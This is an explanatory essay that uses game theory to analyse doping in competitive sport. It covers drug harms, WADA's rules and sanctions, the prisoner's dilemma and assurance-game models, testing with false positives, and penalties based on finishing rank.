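# Doping in Competitive Sport as a Race to the Bottom That Informed Athletes Could Not Stop, and What It Teaches About Delegating Work to AI

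## What doping is, how sport polices it, and the claim to be tested

Doping is the use of a substance or method that a sport's rules prohibit, without a medical exemption. The word entered an English dictionary in 1889, meaning a narcotic potion for slowing down racehorses, according to *Performance-enhancing substances in sport*, a review of 75 years of research. It later came to cover drugs that improve performance. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) now keeps the list of prohibited substances for most international sport.

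Many athletes have broken these rules with drugs they had reason to think harmful. A common explanation is that they saw little choice, because their rivals were doping and a clean athlete would lose. Economists have modeled this as a contest in which each competitor gains by doping but all of them end up worse off. If the model is right, warnings about the drugs would not be enough to end doping. The model would then also be relevant to organizations that hand risky work to AI systems because their competitors do.

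### The drugs

Anabolic steroids are synthetic relatives of testosterone. They activate the androgen receptor in muscle, which speeds up protein building and slows protein breakdown, so an athlete who lifts weights gains more strength from the same training. *Review of WADA Prohibited Substances* (Heuberger and Cohen, 2018), which covers the trial evidence for every class of drug on WADA's list, describes a trial in which 600 mg of testosterone a week raised bench-press and squat strength by 10–20% on average over a placebo. The review found no such gain in endurance.

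The harm is mostly to the heart. Vecchiato, Palermi and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence in *Cardiovascular Implications of the Enhanced Games*, ahead of an event that was to let athletes take such drugs openly. In a Danish national registry, steroid users had more than three times the heart-attack risk of comparable men and 3.6 times the risk of heart failure, over an average of 11 years. They also died of natural causes at 2.24 times the rate of controls of the same age. In a separate study of 140 male weightlifters, the hearts of the 86 who had used steroids for at least two years pumped out an average of 49% of the blood in the left ventricle with each beat, against 58% for the rest. Some of this reverses. Gym users followed through a steroid cycle of about 16 weeks had weaker hearts at the end and normal ones some eight months after stopping, though a study of longer-term users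 found lower pumping capacity even in men who had quit. Steroids also suppress the body's own hormone production, which can leave men infertile and give women male characteristics. *Gender Differences in Anti-Doping Rule Violations Based on a 19-Year Data Analysis* also lists depression, aggression and dependence.

The Danish users were all recreational athletes, and the registry did not record how much they took or for how long. Heavy users tend to train hard and take other drugs, so Vecchiato and colleagues treat most of the evidence as showing association rather than cause.

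Erythropoietin (EPO) is the hormone that prompts the bone marrow to make red blood cells. Doctors began giving a manufactured version to kidney patients with anemia in the 1980s, and cyclists, distance runners and cross-country skiers took it up because more red cells carry more oxygen to the muscles. A transfusion of the athlete's own stored blood or a donor's adds red cells directly. *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* (Chlebowska, Michalak and colleagues, 2026) describes the dangers. As the hematocrit (the share of blood volume made up of red cells) rises, the blood thickens and the clotting system becomes more active. Hard exercise and dehydration, which are normal in a long race, make a clot more likely. A transfusion from a mismatched donor can destroy red cells, shut down the kidneys and kill. However, much of what doctors know about EPO's dangers comes from patients, and there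 is little direct evidence on healthy athletes at doping doses.

Researchers disagree about how much EPO helps. In five placebo-controlled trials, it raised maximal oxygen uptake, a laboratory measure of aerobic capacity, by about 7%. But it made no detectable difference when trained cyclists rode a time trial and an uphill road race. Heuberger and Cohen conclude that no one has shown that EPO improves race results, though they warn against extending that finding to elite riders, whom no one has studied. Vecchiato and colleagues, by contrast, list EPO-type drugs and steroids as having the strongest signs of benefit.

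Growth hormone looks weaker still. Athletes became interested in it because it reduces fat and adds lean mass in adults who lack the hormone, but double-blind trials found no gain in strength or oxygen uptake. The best result is a 3.9% improvement in a 30-second sprint test, in people without endurance training who took daily doses for eight weeks. They also had more swelling, joint pain and tingling.

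Stimulants work on the day of competition by exciting the sympathetic nervous system, which readies the body for effort. The trial evidence for them in sprint and strength events is fairly good. According to *Potential Health Risks Associated with Sports Supplementation Use in Athletes*, ephedrine and high doses of caffeine can cause high blood pressure, a racing heart and, at worst, a heart attack. Cocaine, which some athletes use for alertness, can also disturb the heart's rhythm. Berentsen (2002), in *The Economics of Doping*, calls stimulants race-day drugs and contrasts them with drugs that athletes take months ahead to build muscle, which may have left the body by the time of the event. Many athletes combine several drugs, often without a doctor's advice, which compounds the risks.

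Heuberger and Cohen found good trial evidence of better performance for only five of the 23 classes on the list, from 266 subjects in total. One reason is that anti-doping rules make it nearly impossible to run such trials on professionals. But athletes act on what they believe, so a doping race can happen without trial evidence. A rider who thinks EPO will improve his performance by several percent will be tempted to use it, whether or not a trial would confirm the effect. Athletes' decisions also depend on how harmful they believe a drug is.

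### The rules

The international athletics federation banned stimulants in 1928, and the International Olympic Committee (IOC) began drug testing at the 1968 Games. *Drugs of abuse and the adolescent athlete* reproduces the IOC's definition of doping, which covered the presence of a prohibited substance in the body, regardless of intent. Penalties were modest by later standards. Berentsen reports that as late as 1999 the IOC proposed a suspension of at most six months for a first offence with ephedrine, caffeine or similar stimulants, and of two years for anything else.

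In 1998 police found prohibited drugs in a raid during the Tour de France, part of a doping scandal known as the Festina affair after the cycling team involved. According to *The History of Anti-Doping*, a timeline by the Australian government's anti-doping agency, Sport Integrity Australia, the scandal led to a major rethink of the role of public authorities and exposed the need for an independent international agency. The following February, the International Olympic Committee called the World Conference on Doping in Sport in Lausanne. Delegates adopted the *Lausanne Declaration on Doping in Sport* (1999), which lists the threat to athletes' health among its reasons for acting. According to the International Testing Agency, the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) was founded on 10 November 1999, with sports bodies and governments each providing half its funding.

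WADA's main instrument is the World Anti-Doping Code, which sports bodies sign and apply through their own rules. It took effect in 2004. The current version is WADA's *World Anti-Doping Code 2021* (2020), and WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026) will replace it on 1 January 2027.

WADA considers a substance for the prohibited list if it judges that the substance meets any two of these three criteria:

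1. It enhances performance, or has the potential to.
2. It poses an actual or potential risk to the athlete's health.
3. Its use violates "the spirit of sport", which the Code describes through a list of values such as fair play, health and respect for rules.

So WADA can ban a drug that does no harm or one that nobody has shown to work, and athletes cannot challenge a listing on either ground. Any argument about why people dope therefore needs to separate breaking the rules from damaging one's health, because only the second raises the question of why informed people would hurt themselves.

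An athlete commits a violation if a laboratory finds a prohibited substance in his sample, and nobody has to prove that he meant to take it or was careless. Officials call this strict liability. UKAD's *The World Anti-Doping Code*, a guide by the British agency, describes the athlete as "solely responsible" for what is in his system. Intent does matter when a panel sets the length of the ban. The Code itself also lists ten other violations, including dodging a test, tampering with one, and supplying drugs.

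| Violation | Ban under the 2021 Code |
|---|---|
| Steroids, EPO and other substances with little innocent use | 4 years, or 2 if the athlete proves it was not intentional |
| "Specified" substances, which athletes more often take for reasons other than performance | 2 years, or 4 if the anti-doping body proves intent |
| Three missed tests or failures to report one's whereabouts within 12 months | 2 years, reducible to 1 |
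| Supplying drugs or giving them to an athlete | 4 years to life |
| Third violation within ten years | Life, with few exceptions |

Aggravating circumstances can lengthen a ban by up to two years. An athlete who shows that he bore no fault, for instance because a competitor sabotaged him, serves no ban. One who helps expose others can have up to three-quarters of his ban suspended. An athlete who tests positive in a competition also loses his results, medals and prizes from it. The 2027 Code keeps the standard four-year ban and adds a three-year ban for athletes who cannot disprove intent but can show how the substance entered their bodies and that its use was unrelated to sport performance.

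Testers may demand a sample from an athlete at any time and place. Cycling also set a limit on hematocrit, and WADA later introduced the biological passport, a record of an athlete's blood or steroid values over time that experts check for unnatural changes. A long ban does little to deter doping if hardly anyone gets caught, so economists look at the expected sanction, the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught.

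### Two games that look alike

The model of doping as a race comes from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

Suppose that everyone at a seated concert would accept tired legs for a better view. Each person sees better by standing, whether the others sit or stand. Standing is therefore a dominant strategy, a choice that leaves a player better off than the alternative whatever the others do. So the whole audience stands, and their legs ache, though nobody sees better than if they had all stayed seated. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own, because anyone who sat down alone would be unable to see. A game in which each player has a dominant strategy and all are worse off when all follow it is a prisoner's dilemma.

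The game changes if each person prefers to stay seated as long as the others do, because a slightly better view isn't worth aching legs and annoyed looks, but will stand if the rows in front stand. This is an assurance game, in which each player prefers to hold back only if the others do. It has two Nash equilibria, everybody sitting and everybody standing, and which one the audience ends up in depends on what people expect of each other. Once everyone is standing, an observer could not tell this audience from the previous one by looking.

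Announcements could show which of two standing concert crowds is in an assurance game and which is in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a doctor announces that standing for two hours is bad for the knees. People in both halls keep standing, unless the damage is serious enough to outweigh seeing the band. Then an usher promises, and everyone believes him, that all the other rows will sit down and stay down. People in the assurance game sit, but those in the prisoner's dilemma keep standing because each now expects it to give an unobstructed view.

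The doctor offered information about harm, meaning what the drug or risky practice does to whoever is exposed to it, and the usher offered information about rivals, meaning whether they are in fact holding back. In sport, education programs can teach athletes a drug's dangers, and testing gives them some reason to believe their rivals are clean. WADA comes close to making the point about testing when it defends the rule that athletes must report their whereabouts. It argues, among other things, that the rule lets clean athletes "credibly claim" that testers can reach them at any time. WADA is concerned there with public confidence, but rivals can draw the same conclusion.

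### The claim in four parts

Berentsen builds the usual account into the preferences of his players. Each would rather win without drugs than with them, and each would rather win with drugs than lose without. Set out in full, the claim about real athletes is this:

1. They knew that the drugs were harmful.
2. They would have preferred a clean field.
3. They doped because their rivals did.
4. More knowledge of the harm would not have stopped them.

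Each part could be false while the others hold, and each needs a careful reading.

Researchers published most of the figures above long after the worst years of EPO use in cycling, and the figures are still rough. Knowing the harm therefore has to mean that athletes had good reason to think the drugs were dangerous. Riders who believed that EPO was safe under a good doctor would be evidence against this part of the claim. If there were many of them, better information might have helped more than the model allows.

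An athlete who prefers a clean field prefers a race in which nobody dopes to one in which everybody does. He can still want most of all to be the only one doping, and in a prisoner's dilemma he would. Some athletes may not prefer the clean race. For example, an athlete whose body responds unusually well to a drug may do better when everybody dopes, which gives him a reason to resist reform.

Taken literally, the part of the claim about rivals describes an assurance game, in which an athlete dopes only because others do and would stop if he could be sure they would too. In a prisoner's dilemma, he would dope even against a clean field. People tend to confuse the two because both can end with everyone doping and regretting it. Trustworthy information about rivals could be enough to stop the athlete in an assurance game, but stopping the one in a prisoner's dilemma also takes a penalty that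 makes doping not worth the risk. Athletes may also dope for other reasons, such as team pressure or ambition, and in those cases what rivals do may hardly matter.

The last part of the claim is about something that did not happen, so athletes' own accounts are limited evidence for it, and trials of anti-doping education come closer to testing it. It could also be true of most athletes but false of a few who were wavering. Even if warnings don't change any athlete's choice, they may persuade athletes and officials to back rules that bind everyone. The delegates at Lausanne were thinking of athletes' health when they called for a new agency.

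## Models of the doping race and what information can change in them

Gunnar Breivik described doping as a prisoner's dilemma in 1987, and *The doping dilemma is not the only dilemma in sport* (Haugen, 2023) credits him with being the first to do so. Kjetil Haugen, an economist at Molde University College in Norway, formalized the idea as a game in *The Performance-Enhancing Drug Game* (2004). In his model, two equally good athletes compete for a prize, and each decides in secret whether to take a drug. The drug brings side effects, a bad conscience and the risk of punishment, but an athlete who dopes alone is certain to win. Later models change one or another of these assumptions, which also changes how athletes respond to information.

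### Two equal athletes

Suppose winning is worth 100 to each athlete, and the drug is slightly weaker than the one in Haugen's model. If both athletes are clean or both have doped, each wins half the time. An athlete who dopes alone wins 90% of the time. Each athlete counts the drug's damage to his health as a loss of 10.

If neither athlete dopes, each expects 50. If both dope, each still expects 50 from the race but loses 10 in health, which leaves 40. If only one dopes, he expects 90 from the race, or 80 after the health loss, and his clean rival expects 10.

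An athlete whose rival is clean gets 80 by doping and 50 by staying clean. If the rival dopes, those payoffs are 40 and 10. Doping is better by 30 in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy. Both athletes therefore end up with 40, when they could have had 50 by staying clean. An athlete who could trust his rival's promise to stay clean would still do better by doping.

Suppose that the athletes then learn that the drug is more dangerous than they thought.

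| Health cost the athletes expect | Each, if both are clean | Each, if both dope | Lone doper | Clean rival of a lone doper | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 40 | 80 | 10 | Both dope |
| 30 | 50 | 20 | 60 | 10 | Both dope |
| 45 | 50 | 5 | 45 | 10 | Neither dopes |

When the two athletes know that the drug's harm is 30, three times what they believed, both still take it. The only change is that each ends up with less, a payoff of 20.

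In this game the prize is worth 100, and doping raises an athlete's chance of winning by 40 percentage points whatever his rival does, from 50% to 90% against a clean rival and from 10% to 50% against a doped one. That gain is worth 40, so he dopes if he thinks the damage to his health is less than 40. In general, an athlete dopes if the damage he expects is smaller than the prize multiplied by the gain in his chance of winning. Health warnings fail only if they leave his estimate below that threshold. If the damage is 39, both athletes dope and each can expect 11, but if it is 41, neither dopes and each can expect 50.

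Athletes decide whether to dope based on how harmful they believe it is. If they think the harm is 10 and it is really 60, an accurate warning ends the doping at once. If they think it is 10 and it is really 30, the warning changes nothing, because 30 is still too low to deter them. If they think it is 60 and it is really 30, accurate information starts a doping race that fear had prevented. A historian who claims that more knowledge would not have stopped athletes therefore has to show at least one of two things: that they already had roughly the right idea of the harm, or that the true harm was small compared with what they stood to win.

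Athletes' decisions also depend on how well they believe a drug works. Brachner (2020), in *Sanctions vs. Convictions*, a master's thesis that extends Haugen's game, sums up the 2004 paper as concluding that nobody can fight doping as long as athletes believe strongly enough in the drug. In the example, if both athletes became convinced that a lone doper wins only 55% of the time, doping would be worth 5 to them and cost 10, so they would stop. Since few banned drugs have good trial evidence that they work, news that a drug is weak may sometimes deter athletes more than news that it is dangerous, though it would have to convince people who have watched a rival beat them.

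A larger prize also raises the threshold. If the prize doubles to 200, the same 40 points are worth 80, and athletes who would have refused a drug with a cost of 60 now take it. Berentsen suggests that rising prizes and salaries for top athletes may have caused the surge in doping cases in the late 1990s.

Another doubtful assumption is that the drug helps both athletes equally. Shermer (2012), in *The Doping Dilemma*, a game-theoretic article on professional cycling, quotes a counterexample from Prentice Steffen, a former medical director of the U.S. Postal Service team. Cycling capped hematocrit at 50%, so a rider whose natural level is 39% could raise it much more than one who starts at 49%. Suppose one athlete responds so well that he wins 70% of races when both dope. If the prize is worth 100 and the harm to his health counts as 10, he can expect 60 when both dope and only 50 when neither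 does.

### A favorite and an underdog

Real rivals are rarely equal, and Berentsen's model pits a favorite against an underdog. Shortly before the contest, each secretly decides whether to take a race-day drug. If both take it, each athlete's odds of winning are the same as if neither had.

The drug is worth more to the underdog, even if it improves both athletes equally. A small improvement is more likely to change the winner of a close race than of a lopsided one, and the race becomes closer if only the underdog dopes but more lopsided if only the favorite does. Berentsen shows this with bell-shaped distributions of performance. If the favorite wins 80% of clean races and the drug raises a user's average performance by one standard deviation of the gap between the two performances, doping alone raises the favorite's chance of winning by about 17 percentage points and the underdog's by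 about 36.

Berentsen compares these two gains with the cost of doping as a share of the prize:

- If the cost is below the favorite's gain, both dope.
- If it is above the underdog's gain, neither does.
- If it lies between the two gains, no pair of definite choices is stable.

The simplest case he charts is a drug so strong that a lone doper always wins. Suppose the favorite wins 80% of clean races and the prize is again 100. Doping alone adds 20 to the favorite's expected winnings and 80 to the underdog's, so both dope if doping costs less than 20 and neither does if it costs more than 80.

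When the cost is 44 and both athletes are clean, the favorite has no reason to dope, since he would gain only 20 points. But the underdog does, because doping would raise his chance of winning from 20% to 100%. Once the underdog dopes, the favorite is sure to lose unless he dopes too, which would restore his 80% chance, so he dopes. Doping now raises the underdog's chance only from zero to 20%, so he is better off quitting. The favorite then no longer needs to dope, so he quits too and the cycle starts again.

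Game theorists resolve such cycles with a mixed strategy, in which each player chooses at random with fixed odds that make the opponent's two choices equally good. The odds can also stand for each athlete's uncertainty about what the other does in secret, so the model doesn't require athletes to choose at random. The favorite's probability of doping is the underdog's gain minus the cost, divided by the difference between the two gains, which is (80 − 44) / 60, or 60%. The underdog's probability is the cost minus the favorite's gain, divided by the same difference, or 40%.

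So the favorite dopes more often than the underdog but wins less often than he would in a clean sport, 74.4% of the time instead of 80%, because the underdog sometimes dopes when he is clean. Berentsen shows that the favorite dopes more often than the underdog if the cost is below the average of the two gains, which here is 50. The favorite wins less often than in a clean sport if the cost is above their geometric mean, the square root of their product, which here is 40. Both conditions hold in this example because the cost is 44.

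After paying for the drugs, the favorite has an expected payoff of 48, compared with 80 in a clean sport, and the underdog has 8 instead of 20. Berentsen proves that neither athlete does better in any of his equilibria than in a sport without drugs. This supports the idea that athletes would prefer a clean field, but the result depends partly on his assumption that the odds stay the same when both athletes dope, which rules out Steffen's rider with a low natural hematocrit.

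He also writes that doping is a prisoner's dilemma only between equals, which is slightly too strong. At a cost under 20, doping is the dominant strategy for both of his unequal athletes, and both end up worse off than if neither had doped.

In the unstable range, information about harm changes who is likely to dope but not the expected number of dopers. If the athletes learn that the drug's cost is 60 rather than 44, the favorite's probability of doping falls from 60% to one-third, while the underdog's rises from 40% to two-thirds. The two probabilities always add up to one in this range, so the expected number of dopers stays at one until the cost passes 80, when both athletes stop. The underdog dopes more because the favorite will accept a higher cost only if his rival is more likely to be doped.

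Learning that a rival is clean removes a favorite's reason to dope but gives an underdog a strong one. If testers could prove only that the champion was clean, they would therefore encourage his challengers to dope.

Berentsen's model is meant for duels such as boxing and tennis, or for races in which two leaders are far ahead of everyone else. Athletes in the model also know the odds exactly, which no real athlete does.

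### More athletes, and how organizers split the prizes

Most races have more than two runners and more than one prize. Haugen, Nepusz and Petróczi (2013), in *The Multi-Player Performance-Enhancing Drug Game*, extended the 2004 game to any number of equally good athletes, with a drug that guarantees a doped athlete will beat a clean one. Dopers take the top places, in an order decided by luck, and clean athletes share the rest. The paper counts the expected sanction as the penalty for doping, but harm to health enters the calculation in the same way.

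In a race between three athletes with prizes of 100, 50 and 0, each can expect 50, the average prize, if nobody dopes. An athlete who dopes alone wins 100, a gain of 50. If one rival is doping, a clean athlete competes with the other clean one for 50 and 0 and can expect 25. If he dopes too, he competes with the first doper for 100 and 50 and can expect 75, again a gain of 50. When both rivals dope, he gets nothing by staying clean and can expect 50 by doping. The gain is always 50, so everybody dopes if doping costs less than that, and nobody does if it costs more.

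Haugen and colleagues proved that this holds for any number of athletes when the prizes fall in equal steps. By the same arithmetic, it does not hold with other prizes.

| Prizes for first, second and third | Gain from doping if no rival dopes | If one rival dopes | If both rivals dope | Stable outcomes without randomizing, at a cost of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 50, 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | All dope |
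| 100, 0, 0 | 67 | 50 | 33 | Two dope, one stays clean |
| 100, 100, 0 | 33 | 50 | 67 | All dope, or all stay clean |

If the winner takes everything, the gain from doping shrinks as more athletes dope, because a third doper gets only a one-in-three chance of the prize. With a prize of 100 and a doping cost of 40, two of three athletes dope. They can expect 10 each after costs and the clean athlete gets nothing, whereas in a clean race each of the three could expect 33. The clean athlete need not have better morals than the others. He abstains because a one-in-three chance of 100 is not worth 40, and he would dope if he learned that his rivals were clean.

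This contest also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each of the three athletes dopes with a probability of 80%. An outsider who knew every payoff could still not tell which outcome to expect. Haugen and colleagues found that the range of costs in which this uncertainty can arise widens as the field grows. With a single prize of 100, it runs from 33 to 67 for three athletes and from 10 to 90 for ten. For this reason they worry about cross-country skiing, where organizers have replaced many interval starts with mass starts. In an interval start, a skier in practice competes with the few others at his level, but in a mass start many more have a chance of winning.

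When the winner takes everything, warnings about harm reduce doping gradually. As the known cost rises, the number of dopers drops from three to two at 33, to one at 50 and to none at 67. With equal steps between the prizes, all three athletes dope until the cost reaches 50, and then all three stop together. So a sport's prize list affects how much education can achieve. Haugen and colleagues use the American professional golf tour to show that real prizes do not fall in equal steps, and they point out that organizers would not want them to. Fans pay to see athletes try hard, and flat prizes would give athletes less reason to.

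The last row of the table represents a contest with a cutoff, such as three athletes trying for two places on a national team. If nobody dopes, each is fairly likely to get a place, so a lone doper has little to gain. If the other two dope, a clean athlete will almost certainly miss out. At a cost of 40, an athlete stays clean if he is confident that his rivals will, and dopes if he thinks each of them has more than a 20% chance of doping. This is an assurance game, and it arises among athletes who care only about the place and their own health. Many professionals are in a similar position because they do not expect to win but can lose a contract.

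*The Doping Game* (Brown, 2008), published in *Scientific American*, uses illustrative payoffs for a Tour de France rider. Winning is worth $10 million and a normal year's racing $1 million. A rider who dopes has a 10% chance of getting caught, which costs him $1 million. A clean rider among dopers has a 50% chance of losing his place on the team, which also costs $1 million. In a clean field, a rider expects $1 million if he stays clean and $8.9 million if he dopes. In a doped field, he expects $0.8 million if he dopes. Brown gives $0.4 million for staying clean in a doped field, though the terms he lists add up to a loss of $0.4 million. Doping is the dominant strategy with either figure.

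Brown left out any damage to health. With the corrected figure, and before any harm to health is counted, a rider gains $7.9 million by doping in a clean field but only $1.2 million by doping in a field that already dopes. A rider who valued the damage at $2 million would therefore dope if the others were clean and stop if the others doped. So even with the numbers Brown chose to show that cheating is rational, warnings could end universal doping. It lasts only if riders value the harm at less than $1.2 million or know too little about it.

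Brown's table accompanied the magazine version of Shermer's article, but Shermer's story of how doping spread fits a different game, the assurance game. He writes that once a few elite riders cheat, their competitors must do so too, "even if they only think others are cheating". Leaders who dope then need strong teammates, who dope to do their jobs, and the pressure moves down to the amateurs. Riders in this account start doping because they believe others have started, whereas in Brown's table a rider should dope whatever he thinks the others are doing. If Shermer is right, proof that the field was clean could have kept riders from doping.

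### Athletes who dislike an unfair win

An assurance game can also arise because athletes care how they win. Suppose that each of the two equal athletes, competing for a prize of 100 with a health cost of 10 from doping, counts doping against a clean rival as a loss of 35 but doesn't mind doping against a rival who dopes. The lone doper's payoff then falls from 80 to 45, which is less than the 50 he would get by staying clean. Against a rival who dopes, an athlete still gets 40 by doping and 10 by staying clean.

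Each athlete now wants to do whatever the other does, so both staying clean and both doping are Nash equilibria. Eber (2008), in *The Performance-Enhancing Drug Game Reconsidered*, added fair-play norms to Haugen's game and found that in some cases they make athletes want to match each other. He calls the result a stag hunt, or assurance game. In *Doping and Fair Play* (2009), he describes such athletes as "conditional cooperators".

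Two athletes who both want a clean race may still dope, because staying clean is riskier. An athlete who stays clean against a doper gets a payoff of 10, while a doper gets at least 40 whatever his rival does. With these payoffs, an athlete should stay clean only if he is at least six-sevenths (about 86%) sure that his rival is clean. If he thinks the chances are even, he can expect 30 from staying clean and 42.5 from doping. For this reason, Eber calls doping the "risk-dominant" equilibrium, although both athletes would be better off in the clean one.

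Information about harm matters again here. To stay clean, an athlete needs a level of confidence that his rival will stay clean equal to 40 minus the health cost, divided by 35. That is 86% at a cost of 10 and 43% at a cost of 25. An athlete who is 60% sure his rival will stay clean will dope if he thinks the cost is 10 and stay clean if he learns it is 25, even though 25 is far below the 40 needed to stop a purely self-interested athlete. Health warnings and credible testing would then reinforce each other. A sport that tried only warnings might see no effect and could wrongly conclude that warnings never work.

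Because fair-minded athletes need this confidence, a few people can spoil the clean outcome for the rest. Suppose some athletes have no qualms about doping, so that it is their dominant strategy, and nobody can tell who they are. If more than one potential rival in seven is like that, the fair-minded athletes cannot be 86% sure that any rival will stay clean, and they dope too. Everybody then cheats, though most wish that nobody did. Haugen and colleagues cite a survey that found both kinds of athlete among drug users. Most users wanted to win whatever it took, but some valued the process of competing more than the result.

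Eber suggests that athletes could coordinate by talking beforehand and signing an anti-doping charter. In a prisoner's dilemma the charter would be useless, because everyone would sign and then dope. Among fair-minded athletes it could help, but a signature is weaker evidence than it looks, because an athlete who has decided to dope would also sign. He gets 45 if his rival stays clean and 40 if his rival dopes, so he wants his rival to believe him. He would have no reason to deceive anyone only if his dislike of an unfair win were greater than 40.

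*Guilt Aversion and Reciprocity in the Performance-Enhancing Drug Game* (Cartwright, 2019) compares two reasons for staying clean. Athletes moved by reciprocity treat others as they think others treat them, so their choice depends on how common they think doping is, and a clean sport would need many of them to change their minds at about the same time. Athletes moved by guilt respond to what they think others expect of them. Such an athlete may race clean even if he is sure that his rivals dope, because doping would let down people who trust him. In the two-athlete example, guilt that applied whatever the rival did would lower the athlete's payoff from doping, as the harm to his health does. If guilt lowered it by more than 30, on top of the 10 for his health, staying clean would be his dominant strategy.

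Athletes also compete against each other repeatedly, and Shermer notes that experiments find more cooperation when a prisoner's dilemma lasts for an unknown number of rounds. Players often cooperate at first and then copy the other's last move. Eber (2008), in *Le dilemme du sportif*, a survey of the doping models, concludes that repetition does not fundamentally change the incentive to dope. In the example, suppose that two athletes without any qualms agree to stay clean, and that if one breaks the agreement both will dope from then on. The cheat gains 30 in the first season and loses 10 in every later one, so keeping the agreement is worth it if he expects more than three further seasons. If he knew that the health cost was 30, he would gain only 10 and then lose 30 a season, so expecting one further season would be enough to make keeping the agreement worthwhile.

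All of this depends on each athlete finding out when the other has cheated, which is hard because athletes dope in secret. Losing a race is weak evidence of a rival's doping, since a clean athlete loses to an equally good clean rival half the time. Shermer adds that a code of silence keeps riders from talking openly about doping, which would leave them no way to agree to stop. Without reliable tests, Eber is probably right. But if athletes could trust the tests, repetition would help, and the more harmful they knew the drug to be, the more it would help.

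### Hard training has the same structure

In a 2023 paper, Haugen replaces the drug with training and finds the same game. Two equal athletes can each choose whether to train. Training is a burden, but if only one of them trains, he wins. If both train, each wins half the time, as they would have without training, and both have borne the burden. As long as the prize is worth more than twice the burden of training, both train, though both would be better off if neither did. Haugen extends this to better trainers, diets, running shoes and research, and concludes that sport is full of such dilemmas.

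Athletes know the burden of training because they feel it every day, and they keep training. Training is therefore a fair everyday example of a race that full information does not stop, although many athletes enjoy it more than they do in Haugen's model.

The structure of the game alone is not enough to decide whether a practice should be forbidden. Haugen points out that a dilemma for the players may be good for others. Oil-producing countries would earn more if they all pumped less, but motorists benefit when the countries fail to agree. Spectators likewise benefit when athletes train hard. An argument for banning drugs but not training must also appeal to the harm that drugs do or the kind of contest that people want. Philosophers dispute how far the argument goes. Chwang (2011) sets out the case that athletes would rather have everyone abstain than everyone dope. *Are You Game* (2022)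 objects that this argument cannot justify WADA's present ban if it assumes that doping is always harmful.

Haugen doubts that most businesses face the same dilemma. A prize worth more than twice the cost is a return of over 100%, which is rare in competitive markets because prices stay close to costs. He expects to find such returns in music, literature, film and the visual arts, and among people who make a living from social media. Contests with large prizes also occur inside ordinary organizations. Kräkel's *Doping in Contest-Like Situations* uses a model with a favorite and an underdog to study promotions and appointments as well as sport.

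Whether a firm is in the dilemma depends on what it would lose by holding back. If it would lose only a few sales at a thin profit, the prize is small and Haugen's reasoning holds. But if it would go out of business, the prize is all its future profits, and thin profits this year do not keep it out of the dilemma.

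## Models of testing, sanctions and the people who run them

Suppose a sport starts testing the two equal athletes who compete for a prize of 100. Doping adds 40 to an athlete's expected winnings whatever his rival does but harms his health by the equivalent of 10, so he gains 30 overall. He prefers to stay clean only if the expected sanction exceeds 30.

If testers catch one doper in ten, the penalty must be 300, three times the prize. If they catch half, 60 is enough. Both figures are slightly too high because they ignore the prize that a winner loses by testing positive. But athletes can beat tests, so a sport that tests everybody may still catch few dopers.

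Kirstein (2009), in *Doping, the Inspection Game, and Bayesian Monitoring*, traces this reasoning to the economist Gary Becker, who applied it to crime in 1968. Tests cost money and harsher penalties cost little, so the reasoning implies that a sport could save by testing rarely and punishing severely, but only up to a limit, because a ban cannot take more from an athlete than the rest of his career is worth to him. If testers caught only 1% of dopers, a penalty of 3,000 would be enough to deter doping. If the rest of his career is worth 1,000, testers must catch at least 3% of dopers. If he is about to retire and has only 60 to lose, they must catch half.

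### Missed dopers and wrongly punished athletes

Tests also produce false positives. Suppose that testers catch 10% of dopers but that 1% of clean athletes test positive too. Staying clean then lowers the risk of a penalty by nine percentage points instead of ten, so the penalty must rise from 300 to about 333. If testers catch half of the dopers, it rises only from 60 to about 61. But if they catch 2%, the penalty has to be 3,000, and each clean athlete loses, on average, 30 of the 50 he would otherwise win.

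Testers often choose the level at which a result counts as positive, and so how many clean athletes they wrongly flag and how many dopers they miss. Berentsen's example is cycling's hematocrit limit of 50% for men and 47% for women, which officials introduced when no test could yet tell manufactured EPO from the natural hormone. A rider above the limit had to stop racing for at least 15 days, officially to protect his health. Berentsen suspects that officials used the health argument to avoid legal disputes over an unreliable test. The rule forced Marco Pantani, the 1998 Tour de France winner, out of the 1999 Giro d'Italia just before the end, while he was leading.

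Consider a field of 1,000 athletes, 50 of whom dope, and two possible limits for the same test. The percentages are invented.

| | High limit | Low limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dopers who test positive | 10% | 30% |
| Clean athletes who test positive | 1% | 10% |
| Penalty needed to deter doping | 333 | 150 |
| Expected loss of a clean athlete | 3 | 15 |
| Dopers missed, out of 50 | 45 | 35 |
| Clean athletes punished, out of 950 | about 10 | 95 |

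The low limit catches three times as many dopers and needs less than half the penalty, but it punishes about ten times as many innocent people. With either limit, most of the athletes punished are clean, because clean athletes far outnumber dopers. If half of the field doped, the high limit would catch 50 dopers and only five clean athletes. So as a sport gets cleaner, a larger share of its positive tests are errors, unless the tests improve.

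### Punishing by finishing rank

Berentsen proposes a penalty that depends on where the athlete finished. The winner would receive a larger penalty than the loser, and in the simplest version the loser would receive none.

The case for this rests on the underdog, who gains most from doping. Suppose that the prize is worth 100, the favorite wins 80% of clean races, a lone doper always wins, and the harm to a doper's health is equivalent to losing 10. An underdog who dopes alone then gains 70. Suppose also that a poor test catches 10% of dopers and wrongly accuses 5% of clean athletes.

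With a flat penalty, an underdog who stays clean lowers his risk of punishment by five percentage points, so the penalty has to be 1,400 to deter him from doping. But he can then expect to lose 70 through false positives and win only 20, so he would do better not to compete.

If the sport penalizes only winners, an underdog who dopes wins and faces the full 10% risk of a penalty. If he stays clean, he wins one race in five, so his risk of a wrongful penalty falls from 5% to 1%. Doping now raises his risk by nine percentage points, so a penalty of 778 is enough to deter him. He can expect to lose about 8 of his 20 to wrongful penalties, so he still competes. The sport could instead keep the penalty at 1,400 and carry out 44% fewer tests. Each test deters more because the sport no longer punishes clean losers by mistake, which did nothing to discourage doping.

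Berentsen proves that if a flat penalty keeps both athletes clean and willing to compete, some rank-based penalty does the same with no more tests, and usually with fewer. His proof relies on raising the winner's penalty above the flat one, which the sport cannot do if the flat penalty is already a lifetime ban. In that case, exempting losers saves tests only if the test is poor or the drug very strong. For the two equal athletes, where a lone doper wins 90% of the time, it saves tests only if the false-positive rate is at least a fifth of the detection rate. With a false-positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 10%, exempting the loser would raise the necessary penalty from 333 to 353.

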